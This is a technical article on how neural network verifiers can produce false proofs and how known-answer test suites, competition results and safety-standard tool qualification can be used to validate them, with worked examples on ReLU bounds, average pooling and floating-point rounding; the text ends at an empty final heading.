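# Validating neural network verifiers with known-answer test suites and competition results

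## What a neural network verifier claims and how it can be wrong

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a trained neural network behaves in a specified way for every input in a given region. Ordinary testing cannot do this, because a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points and a test set is finite. Interest in such proofs comes mainly from safety-critical uses. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives one property for such a network: whenever the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not rate either of the two sharp evasive turns as the worst option. A verifier that reports this property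 as proven makes a claim about a continuous range of positions and headings.

A proof of this kind is useful as safety evidence only if there is reason to trust the program that produced it. That reason can come from test instances whose answers are known in advance, or from verifiers' records in a yearly competition. Both depend on exactly what a verifier claims and which of its errors somebody would notice.

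### The verification problem and its verdicts

Let C be the input region, and let h be a function that runs the network and turns its output into a single number, which is positive exactly when the output is acceptable. The verification problem, as Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, state it, is to establish that

h(x) > 0 for all x in C.

For an image classifier, C usually contains every image that differs from a given image by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and h is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If h is positive everywhere in C, no perturbation of that size can change the classification. An input in C with h(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample.

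The names of the verdicts come from logic solvers and can seem backwards at first. The verifier receives a description of a counterexample and looks for an input that satisfies it. Sat (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, so the property is violated. Unsat (unsatisfiable) means that none exists, so the property holds. If the verifier returns unknown or runs out of time, it makes no claim about the property. An instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit.

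A verifier is sound if it never returns unsat when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it settles every instance within its scope instead of returning unknown. Neither property implies the other. A program that returned unknown on every instance would be sound but not complete, while SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, gives up soundness to reach verdicts. It samples the network at many inputs, uses optimisation to push the outputs towards their extremes, and returns unsat if the range it finds contains no violation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the developer's description of these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", since the true range of outputs may extend beyond what the search reached. An unsat verdict on an instance that has a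 counterexample is a false proof, which is the most important error for safety evidence.

### How a verifier reaches a verdict

Many verifiers begin with a cheap search for a counterexample, then compute bounds on the output, and split the problem into smaller ones only if the bounds are too loose to settle it. A network with a single neuron is enough to show each stage. Take

h(x) = 0.05 − ReLU(x − 0.9), with C = [0, 1].

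ReLU, the most common activation function, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For x up to 0.9, the neuron is inactive and h equals 0.05. Above 0.9, the neuron is active and h falls in a straight line, reaching zero at x = 0.95 and −0.05 at x = 1. The property therefore fails, and every x between 0.95 and 1 is a counterexample.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random input, takes a step in the direction that lowers h, moves the result back into C if the step has left it, and repeats. A search that starts at 0.93 follows the gradient to x = 1 and finds the violation, but one that starts at 0.5 stays there because the gradient is zero. Only a tenth of the interval has a useful slope, so twenty random starts would all miss it about 12% of the time. A failed attack therefore does not show that the property holds,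 as Brix and colleagues point out.

If the attack finds nothing, the verifier computes bounds through the network layer by layer. Here x lies in [0, 1], so x − 0.9 lies in [−0.9, 0.1], the neuron's output lies in [0, 0.1], and h lies in [−0.05, 0.05]. If the lower bound on h were above zero, the verifier could return unsat immediately. In larger networks, plain intervals soon become far too wide because they ignore that many neurons depend on the same inputs. For example, when x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic bounds x − x by [−1, 1], even though it is always 0.

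Better methods also track linear relations between neurons. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) uses one such method, DeepPoly, as its running example. DeepPoly gives each neuron two numerical bounds and two linear bounds in terms of other neurons. For a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative, the upper linear bound is the straight line joining the function's values at the two ends of its input range. For h, this line gives ReLU(x − 0.9) ≤ 0.1x, and therefore h(x) ≥ 0.05 − 0.1x. At x = 0.7 that bound is −0.02, although the true value is 0.05. The bound is loose but still sound, because it never exceeds the true value. However, a negative lower bound proves nothing by itself, so a verifier that stops here must return unknown.

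Splitting removes the looseness. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) outlines the procedure for ReLU networks. The verifier picks a neuron and creates one subproblem in which it is active and one in which it is inactive. The neuron is linear in each subproblem, so a linear programming solver can look for an input that meets all the linear constraints. If every branch of the resulting tree is infeasible, the verdict is unsat. In the example, the inactive branch covers x ≤ 0.9, where h is 0.05 and no violation is possible. In the active branch, h equals 0.95 − x, and the solver can return x = 1 as a counterexample, so one split is enough. In general, the tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so verifiers put much of their effort into tighter bounds that make splits unnecessary, and competitions impose time limits.

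### A false proof on one neuron

Suppose a programming error makes the verifier shrink the input region by 20% around its centre, to [0.1, 0.9]. On that interval x − 0.9 is never positive, so the neuron's output is zero and the computed lower bound on h is 0.05. The verifier returns unsat without splitting. Every step after the shrinking is correct, but the proof is false because the true region contains the counterexample x = 1.

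Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced a similar error into two working verifiers to see whether their test instances would reveal it. The one-neuron case shows that detection depends on where the counterexamples lie. A region shrunk by 5% would reach up to 0.975 and still contain some of them, so the faulty verifier could return the correct verdict. The false proof appears only when the shrinkage exceeds 10%. The attack search can also mask the fault. If it runs on the full interval and one of its starting points is above 0.9, the verifier correctly returns sat, and the faulty bound computation does not affect the result.

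### Why a false proof is harder to notice

A wrong sat verdict is easy to expose because the verifier has to supply an input, and anyone can run the network once on that input to see whether the property fails. This requires no understanding of the verifier, and the result is clear except in borderline cases, where it depends on rounding. In the 2026 competition, the organisers ran this check on the submitted counterexamples and counted 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for one entrant, Agate. Its developer reports, in the account by Ladner and colleagues, that a last-minute bug in the code that processed its counterexamples had made them invalid. The check can also catch an invalid counterexample when the verdict is correct. On a benchmark of networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, eight other tools each found valid counterexamples for 17 instances, and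 Agate received exactly 17 penalties, so its verdicts there were probably right.

A false proof comes with no input that a user can run to check it. In the example, a user who receives the verdict unsat could try the network at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, find h = 0.05 each time, and take this as confirmation. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) notes that a reported violation is easy to confirm, whereas a report that none exists usually comes with no witness of its correctness. A false proof can also put a faulty network into service, while a wrong sat verdict wastes an engineer's time on a fault that the network does not have.

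Complexity theory helps explain the imbalance. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with simple linear properties, so a counterexample is quick to check, although finding one may take exponentially long. No comparably short proof is known for the claim that no counterexample exists.

Some verifiers can nevertheless write out a longer proof. In the method that Isac and colleagues introduced in 2022, the verifier records its tree of splits and, for each closed branch, stores a list of multipliers. Farkas' lemma, a classical result on linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints cannot all be satisfied. The multipliers combine the constraints into a contradiction, a sum that must equal zero but that the bounds on the variables keep below zero. A small separate program can then check every branch. For the one-neuron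 network, the faulty verifier would have to close the active branch by claiming that a violation needs x ≥ 0.95 while the region allows only x ≤ 0.9. A checker that takes the region from the original specification would use x ≤ 1, find no contradiction, and reject the proof.

Adding proof production to the verifier Marabou increased its running time on ACAS Xu properties by only 5.7% on average. The size of the proofs is a larger obstacle. Isac and colleagues returned to the method in 2025 because its proofs tend to be extremely large, and their best algorithm reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average. Proofs also help only with verifiers that have been adapted to produce them. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring unsat proofs as a longer-term goal of the competition, so for now users will often have to judge an unsat verdict by what is known about the verifier that produced it.

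### Where errors enter

Between the theory of a verification method and the verdict on a user's screen there are at least five places where soundness can fail.

- The theory itself may contain a mistake, since the soundness of a new bounding method traditionally rests on a manual pen-and-paper proof, as Singh and colleagues note.
- The code may depart from the theory: Zhou and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds for several verifiers, silently assumed that the windows of an average-pooling layer never overlap or leave gaps, and returned wrong bounds when they did.
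- An external solver may return a wrong answer or receive a badly posed question, and Zhou and colleagues report that trouble of this kind lay behind unsound results from Marabou in the 2023 competition.
- Rounding can invalidate a bound that is correct on paper, because, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue, bounding the exact output of a network does not bound the output that the deployed network computes in finite precision.
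- The verifier may misread its input files, a risk that was higher while the common format for properties had no standard parser and each team wrote its own, with what Ladner and colleagues call subtle differences in the syntax that the tools accepted.

Checking one of these places can leave errors in the others. Singh and colleagues built ProveSound, a program that automatically checks whether a bounding method is mathematically sound for arbitrary networks. It checks a specification of the method written in a small purpose-built language, because libraries such as auto_LiRPA are too large and intricate for existing program verifiers. Even a flawless specification therefore does not rule out a wrong assumption in the library's pooling code.

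Researchers have known about such errors almost since public verifiers existed. *Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification: A Comparative Study* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) compared several published methods on common problems and found contradictory verdicts, which exposed bugs in the published implementations. Comparing verdicts can reveal an error even when the right answer is unknown, because two opposite verdicts on the same instance can't both be right. It can't reveal an error when all the verifiers agree or when only one reaches a verdict. The problem has persisted as the tools have matured. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) reports an implementation bug and several concerns about numerical tolerances in popular verifiers, found using instances whose answers were known by construction.

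### The competition and tool qualification

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In the first edition each team ran its own tool on its own hardware, which made the results hard to compare. From 2021 the organisers installed and ran the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost, and the competition adopted two common file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties. A format for counterexamples followed in 2022. The 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 3,618 instances in 30 benchmarks, ranging from ACAS Xu to image classifiers and controllers for power systems. A correct verdict earns points and an incorrect one loses many more. Ladner and colleagues state that the correct verdict is generally not known beforehand, so the scoring has to rely largely on cross-checking, in which a valid counterexample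 from one tool refutes the unsat verdicts of the others.

Safety standards for aircraft, road vehicles and industrial control require a project to show that a software tool is fit for its intended use, rather than rely on the tool's reputation, when nobody checks its output by other means. They require more evidence if an unnoticed tool error could do more harm. This process is called tool qualification. Tool validation is the part that tests whether the tool meets its stated requirements in its intended use. Some standards also give weight to service history, the recorded past use of a product. A verifier cannot put a fault into a network, but it can fail to report one, which is what happens when it produces a false proof. Test instances with known answers look like material for tool validation, and seven years of competition results look at first sight like a service history.

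## What tool validation would require of test cases for a verifier

Known-answer tests count towards tool qualification only if they supply the evidence safety standards require. The main standards are DO-330 for aviation (ED-215 in Europe), part 8 of ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and part 3 of IEC 61508 for industrial control and the many sectors that build on it. All three predate the first neural network verification competition, so a project has to work out how their general rules apply to a verifier.

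### How the standards would classify a verifier

In aviation, the software standard DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria, which Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*. Criterion 1 covers tools such as code generators, whose output becomes part of the airborne software. The worst a verifier can do is fail to detect an error, which normally puts it under criterion 3. It moves to criterion 2 if the project also uses its verdicts to justify skipping another activity. Lawford, in *Tools, Evidence, Arguments & Standards*, gives the example of a team that proves its code correct against its low-level requirements and then skips unit tests. A verifier would also fall under criterion 2 if a team used it to prove a network robust and then cut back its tests on the flight computer.

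This matters only for the two most critical software levels, where criterion 2 raises the tool qualification level (TQL) from TQL-5, the least demanding, to TQL-4. Lawford reproduces a count of 14 objectives at TQL-5 and 24 more at TQL-4. According to Pothon, a user can meet the TQL-5 objectives without any data from the tool's developer, which helps if the verifier is a research program with no development records. At TQL-4, somebody has to describe every function of the tool and verify that the tool matches the description.

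ISO 26262 sets a tool's confidence level from two judgements, its impact and its error detection class. The impact is TI2 if a malfunction could introduce an error or fail to detect one, so a verifier is TI2. The error detection class depends on how confident the project is that it would prevent or notice the malfunction. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium, and TD3 anything less. A false proof gives the user nothing to check, so a project with no other safeguard could hardly claim better than TD3. TI2 and TD3 together give tool confidence level TCL3, the most demanding.

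A second verifier might improve error detection. Lawford considers a project that checks the same property with two tools and compares their answers. He suggests that, on a literal reading of ISO 26262 and DO-330, neither tool would need qualification. However, this does not extend to anything the tools share. In his example, two provers check each other's answers to questions from a table-checking program, but that program still needs qualification. Similarly, comparing two neural network verifiers that both rely on the library auto_LiRPA for their bounds would not independently check that library.

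IEC 61508 is more lenient. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, places static analysis tools in class T2, which covers tools that can miss a defect but cannot create one. A verifier fits that description. Only tools in class T3, which includes compilers, need evidence that they conform to their specification. AbsInt, a vendor of static analysers, notes that a T2 tool must still have a specification, and that a project may use the T3 forms of evidence for it. On a strict reading, the current edition lets a project use a verifier that nobody has validated, but clause 7.4.4.5 requires the project to assess how far it relies on the tool, identify how tool failures could affect the software, and mitigate them.

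EL-Sayed criticises this edition because its tool requirements do not become stricter as the safety integrity level rises, which is the standard's measure of how dependable a safety function must be. The plans he presented for a third edition would change this. If a tool could miss errors that nobody else would detect, and the safety impact was at the highest of four levels, the standard would highly recommend evidence about the tool's specification and its verification.

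### What validation by test has to show

Under DO-330, the user starts by writing tool operational requirements, which describe what the project needs from the tool. These must be "complete, accurate, verifiable, and consistent", as quoted in the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1044 Clarification of Objective 4 from DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0* (2020). They must also cover every process that the project wants to eliminate, reduce or automate by using the tool, according to the user group's earlier paper, *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018).

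The second condition is hard for a verifier to meet because most verifiers read a network from an ONNX file, whereas tests on the flight computer run compiled code with its own arithmetic. If a project drops some of those tests because of a proof, its requirements have to account for errors introduced during compilation, which a proof about the ONNX file alone does not cover.

The user then runs the tool in its operational environment, meaning the machines and settings the project will use. Some tests check the tool against the written requirements, while others check whether it meets the project's needs, including any the requirements omit. If the environment changes, the user has to reconsider these tests. Pothon's example is a workstation upgrade, and for a verifier a new graphics processor would be a similar change. At every level the user must also analyse how the tool's known problems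 affect the requirements, so a verifier's public bug reports become part of the evidence.

DO-330 also requires a way to ensure that the tool is deterministic, which the Forum for Aeronautical Software lists among the minimum contents of a TQL-5 plan. Many verifiers start their attacks at random points, add numbers in a varying order on a graphics processor, and stop at a time limit. They can therefore return sat for an instance on one run and unknown on the next. Fixing the random seed removes part of this variation, and repeating each test case shows how much remains. A change between sat and unknown is only inconvenient, but a change between sat and unsat means that one of the verdicts is wrong.

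Clause 11.4.9 in part 8 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers the validation of software tools. It requires evidence that the tool meets the requirements specified for its purpose, an analysis of every malfunction that occurs during validation, and an examination of how the tool reacts to anomalous operating conditions. The analysis of a malfunction must cover its possible consequences and the measures that would avoid or detect it. A failed test therefore need not rule a tool out. For example, if a verifier gives wrong bounds for one type of layer, the project can ban that layer and check that none of its networks contains it.

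Wildmoser (2013), in *Tool Validation*, a tutorial on the 2011 edition, gives a corrupted installation, too little memory, a slow processor and several copies running at once as examples of anomalous conditions, and advises repeating the ordinary tests under them. He also warns that, in his company's experience, it is easy to generate ten million tests but hard to analyse a thousand failures, many of which turn out to have the same cause.

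Clause 7.4.4.7 of IEC 61508 requires the record of a tool validation to include the version of the tool's manual, the functions validated, the test cases and their results, and any discrepancy between expected and actual results. Each test case therefore needs an expected result, so an instance whose answer is unknown cannot serve as a test case.

Each approval also covers only a particular version and use. IEC 61508 requires each new version of an offline support tool to be qualified, and Pothon notes that under DO-330 a tool is qualified only for a specific system. Bagnara, in a presentation on tool qualification, puts the final responsibility on the tool user and calls claims about "certified tools" a marketing hoax. A research group can therefore publish a test suite for its verifier, but it can't qualify the verifier for every project that might use it.

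A joint committee of SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) is drafting guidelines, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, for aeronautical systems that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. At the time, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, although EUROCAE had listed the end of 2026 as the target. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning names formal methods as one way to show that a network is robust. These efforts are mainly about the network and how a company develops it. A verifier is conventional software, even though it analyzes neural networks, so DO-330 fits it without special adaptation unless the final guidelines add something for such tools.

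An alternative to testing the tool is to check every output. Wildmoser contrasts the two approaches, and a NASA study led by Rockwell Collins between 2014 and 2016 tried both on Kind 2, a program that checks models of control software. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the study, in which the team produced a simulated qualification package for Kind 2. *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, by Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues, also reports a second case study, in which Kind 2 wrote proof certificates and a separate checker confirmed them, so the checker needed qualification instead of Kind 2. The same approach could work for a neural network verifier that produces proofs. The test cases would then have to exercise the checker and include invalid proofs that it must reject.

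### Requirements for the test cases

Each test case in a verifier's validation suite needs to check a written requirement. For example, the qualification kits that AbsInt sells for its analysers list the tool's functions as requirements, state the conditions under which its results are valid, and supply test cases for every functional requirement. The requirement "verifies the robustness of ReLU networks" would be too vague to test. A more useful version would name the permitted layers and file format, limit the input region to a box, and require that the verifier return unsat only if h(x) > 0 for every x in that box. It would also have to specify whether h(x) means the exact value or the rounded value that a computer produces. A separate requirement should set how often the verifier must reach a verdict, since a verifier that never reaches one is still sound.

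The expected verdict needs a justification that does not depend on the verifier under test. For a sat case, the test writer can supply a counterexample and run the network on it. An unsat case takes more work and can be justified by a hand calculation, a construction that guarantees the property, or a complete enumeration if the network is small enough. Agreement among other verifiers is weaker evidence, since they may share a library or misread the file format in the same way.

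The suite must contain both sat and unsat cases. Only a sat case can expose a false proof, since a program that always printed unsat would pass a suite of only unsat cases. Unsat cases are needed to show that the verifier can prove anything and that it does not report violations where there are none. A convenient way to get both is to use one network twice with slightly different thresholds in the property, so that the correct verdict changes while almost everything else stays the same.

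The number of test cases grows with the number of features and combinations they must cover. Wildmoser recommends restricting the tool to the features the project needs and scanning real inputs to see which features occur. For a verifier, a script could list every layer type and parameter setting in the project's ONNX files. The suite would then test each feature alone, each meaningful pair, and all of them together at least once. Twelve layer types give 66 pairs. Solver options and hardware modes multiply the total, since a verifier may use different code on a graphics processor or in single precision. A project can avoid much of this growth by allowing only one fixed configuration.

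The test cases have to reach the code behind each listed feature. If the first bounds settle every case, a verifier could pass the suite without ever calling its external linear programming solver. DO-330 has rules for such external components, but it requires tests that exercise every function the tool uses in them only at TQL-1, which does not apply to a verifier. The suite therefore has to include instances that can be settled only by splitting, and its developer has to confirm from the log that the solver ran.

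Some cases should lie at the edge of the property, where the smallest value of h is just above or just below zero. In the one-neuron example, shrinking the region by even 5% would have produced a false proof if the only counterexamples had been at the very end of the interval. Edge cases also include single-point regions and networks with very large or very small weights. Rounding limits how close to zero the smallest value of h can be, because below some margin the correct verdict is uncertain.

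Another group of test cases contains input that the verifier must refuse, such as an unsupported activation function, a truncated file, or a property with more inputs than the network has. The expected result is an error or unknown, never sat or unsat. A faulty program can easily answer anyway. For example, suppose a network contains an invalid weight, which computers represent as NaN ("not a number"), and NaN spreads to the computed lower bound on h. A program that returns unknown if the bound is at most zero, and unsat otherwise, will return unsat, because any comparison of NaN with zero is false. Or suppose a typo makes the lower limit of an input larger than its upper limit. The region is then empty and contains no counterexample, so unsat is logically correct, but the engineer learns nothing about the network. The written requirements should state that the verifier must reject an empty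 region.

Finally, the suite should include cases that the developer has not seen, although none of the three standards makes this a general condition for tool validation. A developer who has the whole suite will fix each failure until every case passes, but these fixes may not improve the code in general, and similar errors may remain in cases outside the suite. A tester can hold back some cases or generate new ones from a fresh random seed for each version.

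The suite also needs checking. Wildmoser treats it as a product with its own verification and validation. An error in the expected verdicts could make a sound verifier look faulty, or lead the developer to build the same error into the verifier.

### A worked requirement: average pooling

An average-pooling layer shrinks its input by averaging groups of neighbouring values. Along a single row, it averages a window of k values, moves s places to the right and repeats, where k is the kernel size and s is the stride. The windows lie side by side if s equals k, overlap if s is smaller and leave gaps if s is larger. auto_LiRPA computed wrong bounds for layers whose windows overlap or leave gaps. A test suite drawn from typical image classifiers could easily miss both cases, because PyTorch, the library in which researchers build most networks, sets s equal to k by default.

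Take the requirement "average-pooling layers are bounded correctly for every permitted stride and kernel size". Its test cases can be simple enough to check by hand. Let the network consist of one pooling layer without padding, fix every input at 0 except one, and let that input range over [0, 1]. Define

h(x) = c − (sum of the layer's outputs),

where c is a threshold chosen by the author. If m windows contain the varying input, each adds 1/k of its value to the sum, so the sum is at most m/k. The property h(x) > 0 therefore holds throughout the region exactly when c is greater than m/k.

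| k | s | Number of inputs | Varying input | m | Largest sum | Sat case | Unsat case | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | third | 1 | 0.5 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.75 | windows side by side |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | second | 2 | 1 | c = 0.75 | c = 1.25 | input shared by two windows |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | fifth | 1 | 0.5 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.75 | window after a gap |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | third | 0 | 0 | none | c = 0.25 | input inside a gap |
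| 1 | 2 | 3 | third | 1 | 1 | c = 0.75 | c = 1.25 | smallest kernel |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | first | 1 | 0.25 | c = 0.125 | c = 0.375 | kernel as long as the row |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | any | – | – | refuse | refuse | invalid stride |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | any | – | – | refuse | refuse | kernel longer than the row |

A faulty verifier that ignores the stride and always places the windows side by side would pass the cases for k = 2 and s = 2. With s = 1, the second input belongs to both windows, but the verifier counts it once and computes 0.5 as the largest sum. For c = 0.75, it therefore obtains a lower bound of 0.25 on h and returns unsat. This is a false proof, because h is actually −0.25 when the second input equals 1. With s = 3, the verifier places the second window on the third and fourth inputs, misses the fifth, and gives another false proof for c = 0.25.

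As in the one-neuron example, the attack search can hide the fault. Here h falls steadily as the varying input rises, so an ordinary attack would move that input straight to 1 and return sat. The tester could expose the fault by switching the attack off or reading the computed bounds directly. But DO-330 covers the tool as the project will use it, normally with the attack on. The suite therefore also needs instances whose counterexamples the attack fails to find.

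Testing every permitted setting need not take an enormous number of cases. Suppose the operational requirements allow kernel sizes and strides from 1 to 7, which gives 49 pairs. For kernel size k and stride s, a row of k + s inputs holds exactly two windows. A script that varies each input in turn, and creates both a sat and an unsat case where both are possible, produces 728 cases, each of which takes almost no computing time. For images, if the kernel and stride can differ between height and width, the 49 pairs become 2,401 combinations. The author could run them all, or argue that the code treats the two directions separately and test a selection.

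Average pooling is linear, so its input weights determine what the layer does, and varying one input at a time checks every weight. The suite also needs cases with pooling before and after a ReLU, and after a convolution, because the one-input cases do not test how the verifier combines pooling with other layers. Padding, which adds artificial values around the border, would need its own cases if the project permitted it.

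### Two precedents: Ada and Juliet

Known-answer suites have a long history outside machine learning. The United States Department of Defense sponsored one for compilers of Ada, the programming language it commissioned in the 1970s. The suite was first called the Ada Compiler Validation Capability and later the Ada Conformity Assessment Test Suite. Each test has an objective drawn from the language standard, and its name encodes the relevant chapter and section. Some tests are valid programs that check their own results and report whether they passed. Others contain deliberate errors, and a compiler passes only if it rejects every one.

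The Ada programme showed that developers of competing tools could accept one test suite as a condition for approval. Independent laboratories ran the tests, and compilers had to pass every test that applied to them. Vendors could dispute a test, and the organisers withdrew tests that proved to be wrong. This worked largely because a detailed language standard defined the right answers. Neural network verifiers have no comparable standard. ONNX defines the layers but does not specify how a verifier should treat rounding.

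A certificate covered less than many buyers assumed. A validated compiler could still be slow or produce poor code, and the Department of Defense later sponsored a separate suite to evaluate such qualities. The official validation reports warned that a compiler might contain nonconformities that the tests had not found. The tests were also public, so vendors ran them in advance and repaired whatever failed. A pass showed that the compiler handled those programs, which helped keep dialects of the language from spreading, but it gave less information about kinds of programs the suite did not cover.

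Juliet is closer to what a verifier needs because it tests tools that look for faults. The US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software wrote it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distributes it. It consists of tens of thousands of small C, C++ and Java programs. A typical case contains a function with one planted flaw, such as a write beyond the end of a buffer, next to similar functions without the flaw. An analyser should report only the flawed function. Other variants place the same flaw behind branches, loops and calls, so the results show which program structures make the tool fail.

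In NIST's *SATE V Report*, Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues (2018) argue that test material for static analysers should be realistic, numerous enough for statistics, and supplied with known answers. Juliet meets the last two criteria, but its programs are short and artificial, so a tool can do well on them and still miss the same type of flaw in a large application. Production software is realistic, but nobody has a complete list of its flaws. Small pooling networks have the same limitation as Juliet's programs. They can show that a calculation is wrong, but not how the verifier behaves on a large image classifier.

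Juliet also provided a test of soundness. *SATE V Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* (Black and Ribeiro, 2016) sets out conditions for analysers that claim never to be wrong, under which a single incorrect finding disqualifies the tool. Black and Ribeiro applied these criteria to Frama-C, an analyser for C programs, on relevant parts of Juliet. Frama-C satisfied them, and its reports also revealed three systematic mistakes in Juliet that affected 416 test cases. Juliet recorded the locations of the flaws planted on purpose, but it also contained flaws introduced by accident. A verifier's suite carries the same risk in its unsat cases, since a network may contain a counterexample that nobody planted.

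## What counts as the right answer when arithmetic is rounded

The expected verdict of a test case can depend on how the computer rounds. Networks often run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant decimal digits, so the processor rounds the result of almost every operation. Rounding doesn't affect the verdict if h stays far from zero over the whole region, but if h comes close to zero somewhere, its rounded value may have the opposite sign from its exact value.

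### Three meanings of "the property holds"

The property can hold in exact real arithmetic, where h is the mathematical function that the stored weights define, without rounding. The hand calculations for pooling layers and the theory behind most verifiers use this meaning. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2 and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own computations.

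The property can also hold in a reference execution, where a specific version of a program runs the network and the rounded output counts as h. Anyone with the same software and a similar processor can then recheck a counterexample, but not an unsat verdict.

Safety evidence must apply to the deployed program running on its own hardware. That program may use a lower precision than the reference, add terms in a different order, or merge several operations into one. It may also depart from the default rules of IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Murray ran individual multiplications and additions through TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, and found that in single and double precision it replaces very small results with zero. Users have no supported way to turn this off. If the order of addition varies between runs, as it can on a graphics processor, the deployed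 program has no single value of h for a given input.

### How the order of addition changes a verdict

Suppose that at some input h is the sum of five terms:

1 + 4×10⁻⁸ + 4×10⁻⁸ − 1 − 5×10⁻⁸.

The exact sum is 3×10⁻⁸, so the input is not a counterexample in real arithmetic. In single precision, the next number after 1 is about 1 + 11.9×10⁻⁸. Adding less than half of that gap to 1 gives 1, while adding slightly more than half rounds up to the next number.

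| Order of addition | Intermediate results | Computed h |
|---|---|---|
| left to right | 1, 1, 0 | −5×10⁻⁸ |
| small positive terms first, then 1, −1 and the last term | 8×10⁻⁸, 1 + 11.9×10⁻⁸, 11.9×10⁻⁸ | 6.9×10⁻⁸ |
| 1 and −1 first, then the rest | 0, 4×10⁻⁸, 8×10⁻⁸ | 3×10⁻⁸ |

A program that adds from left to right loses both small positive terms and computes a violation. Rounding can also hide a violation. If the last term is −9×10⁻⁸, the exact sum is −1×10⁻⁸ and the input is a counterexample, but a program that adds the small positive terms first computes 2.9×10⁻⁸. In double precision, the gap between 1 and the next larger number is about 2×10⁻¹⁶, so all three orders give the right sign in both cases. A verifier that works in double precision can therefore give a different result from a network that runs in single precision, even if neither contains a bug.

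A classical bound limits the damage. If a program adds n numbers in any order, the result differs from the exact sum by at most about

(n − 1) · u · (sum of the absolute values),

where u is half the gap after 1, or about 6×10⁻⁸ in single precision. For the five terms, this comes to 4.8×10⁻⁷. A margin larger than that would keep its sign in every order, whereas the actual margin is sixteen times smaller. The bound grows with the size of the layer: for a thousand terms whose absolute values add up to 10, it is about 6×10⁻⁴. Actual errors are usually much smaller, because individual rounding errors partly cancel.

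### Evidence from real verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, made the first systematic attempt to refute verifiers this way. They studied MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the question into an optimisation problem and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver that works in double precision. They took 32 test images from each of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), all of which MIPVerify had found robust. They then changed the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just prove robustness, and searched nearby for an image that PyTorch would classify differently.

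Jia and Rinard tried five of PyTorch's convolution routines, which made 320 cases, and found a counterexample in 82. The rate depended strongly on the routine. They succeeded in 32 of 64 cases against Winograd convolution, a fast method for graphics processors that has larger rounding errors, but in only 8 against matrix multiplication on the same processor. The dataset also mattered, with 66 of the 82 counterexamples on CIFAR-10. In the cases where they found no counterexample, the verifier often ran out of time before the search could get close enough to the boundary, so 82 is a lower limit.

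Jia and Rinard chose these inputs to lie at the edge of what the verifier could prove, where a verifier with looser bounds would normally return "unknown". They confirmed this with CROWN, an incomplete verifier that computes linear bounds. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the adjusted ones. However, when they also chose the weights, they constructed a network for which CROWN gave a false proof, with counterexamples for all five routines.

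Murray asked whether looseness would also protect a Lipschitz-based certifier. Such a program computes a limit on how fast the network's output can change, and certifies an image if the winning class leads by more than the output could change within the permitted distance. He tested the certifier that Tobler, Syeda and Murray had published in 2025, and found counterexamples for all three networks he tried, even though the certifier had a machine-checked proof of correctness and calculated in exact fractions. The counterexamples were at distances between about 4×10⁻⁸ and 2×10⁻⁶. His search found none at the distances for which people use these networks, which are between 0.141 and 0.3.

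He then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold while the network stayed almost the same in exact arithmetic. At the normal distance, 24 of the 9,549 certified MNIST images now had a neighbour that the network classified differently. So did 2.5% of the certified images in Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 7.9% of those in CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on each dataset.

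For an ordinary network with comfortable margins, a proof in real arithmetic will therefore usually also hold for a single-precision program. But the proof does not show whether the network is ordinary, since the certifier gave almost the same results for the altered networks as for the originals. A project that buys a network from an outside supplier would have to check the network's rounding errors separately.

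### Theoretical and practical soundness

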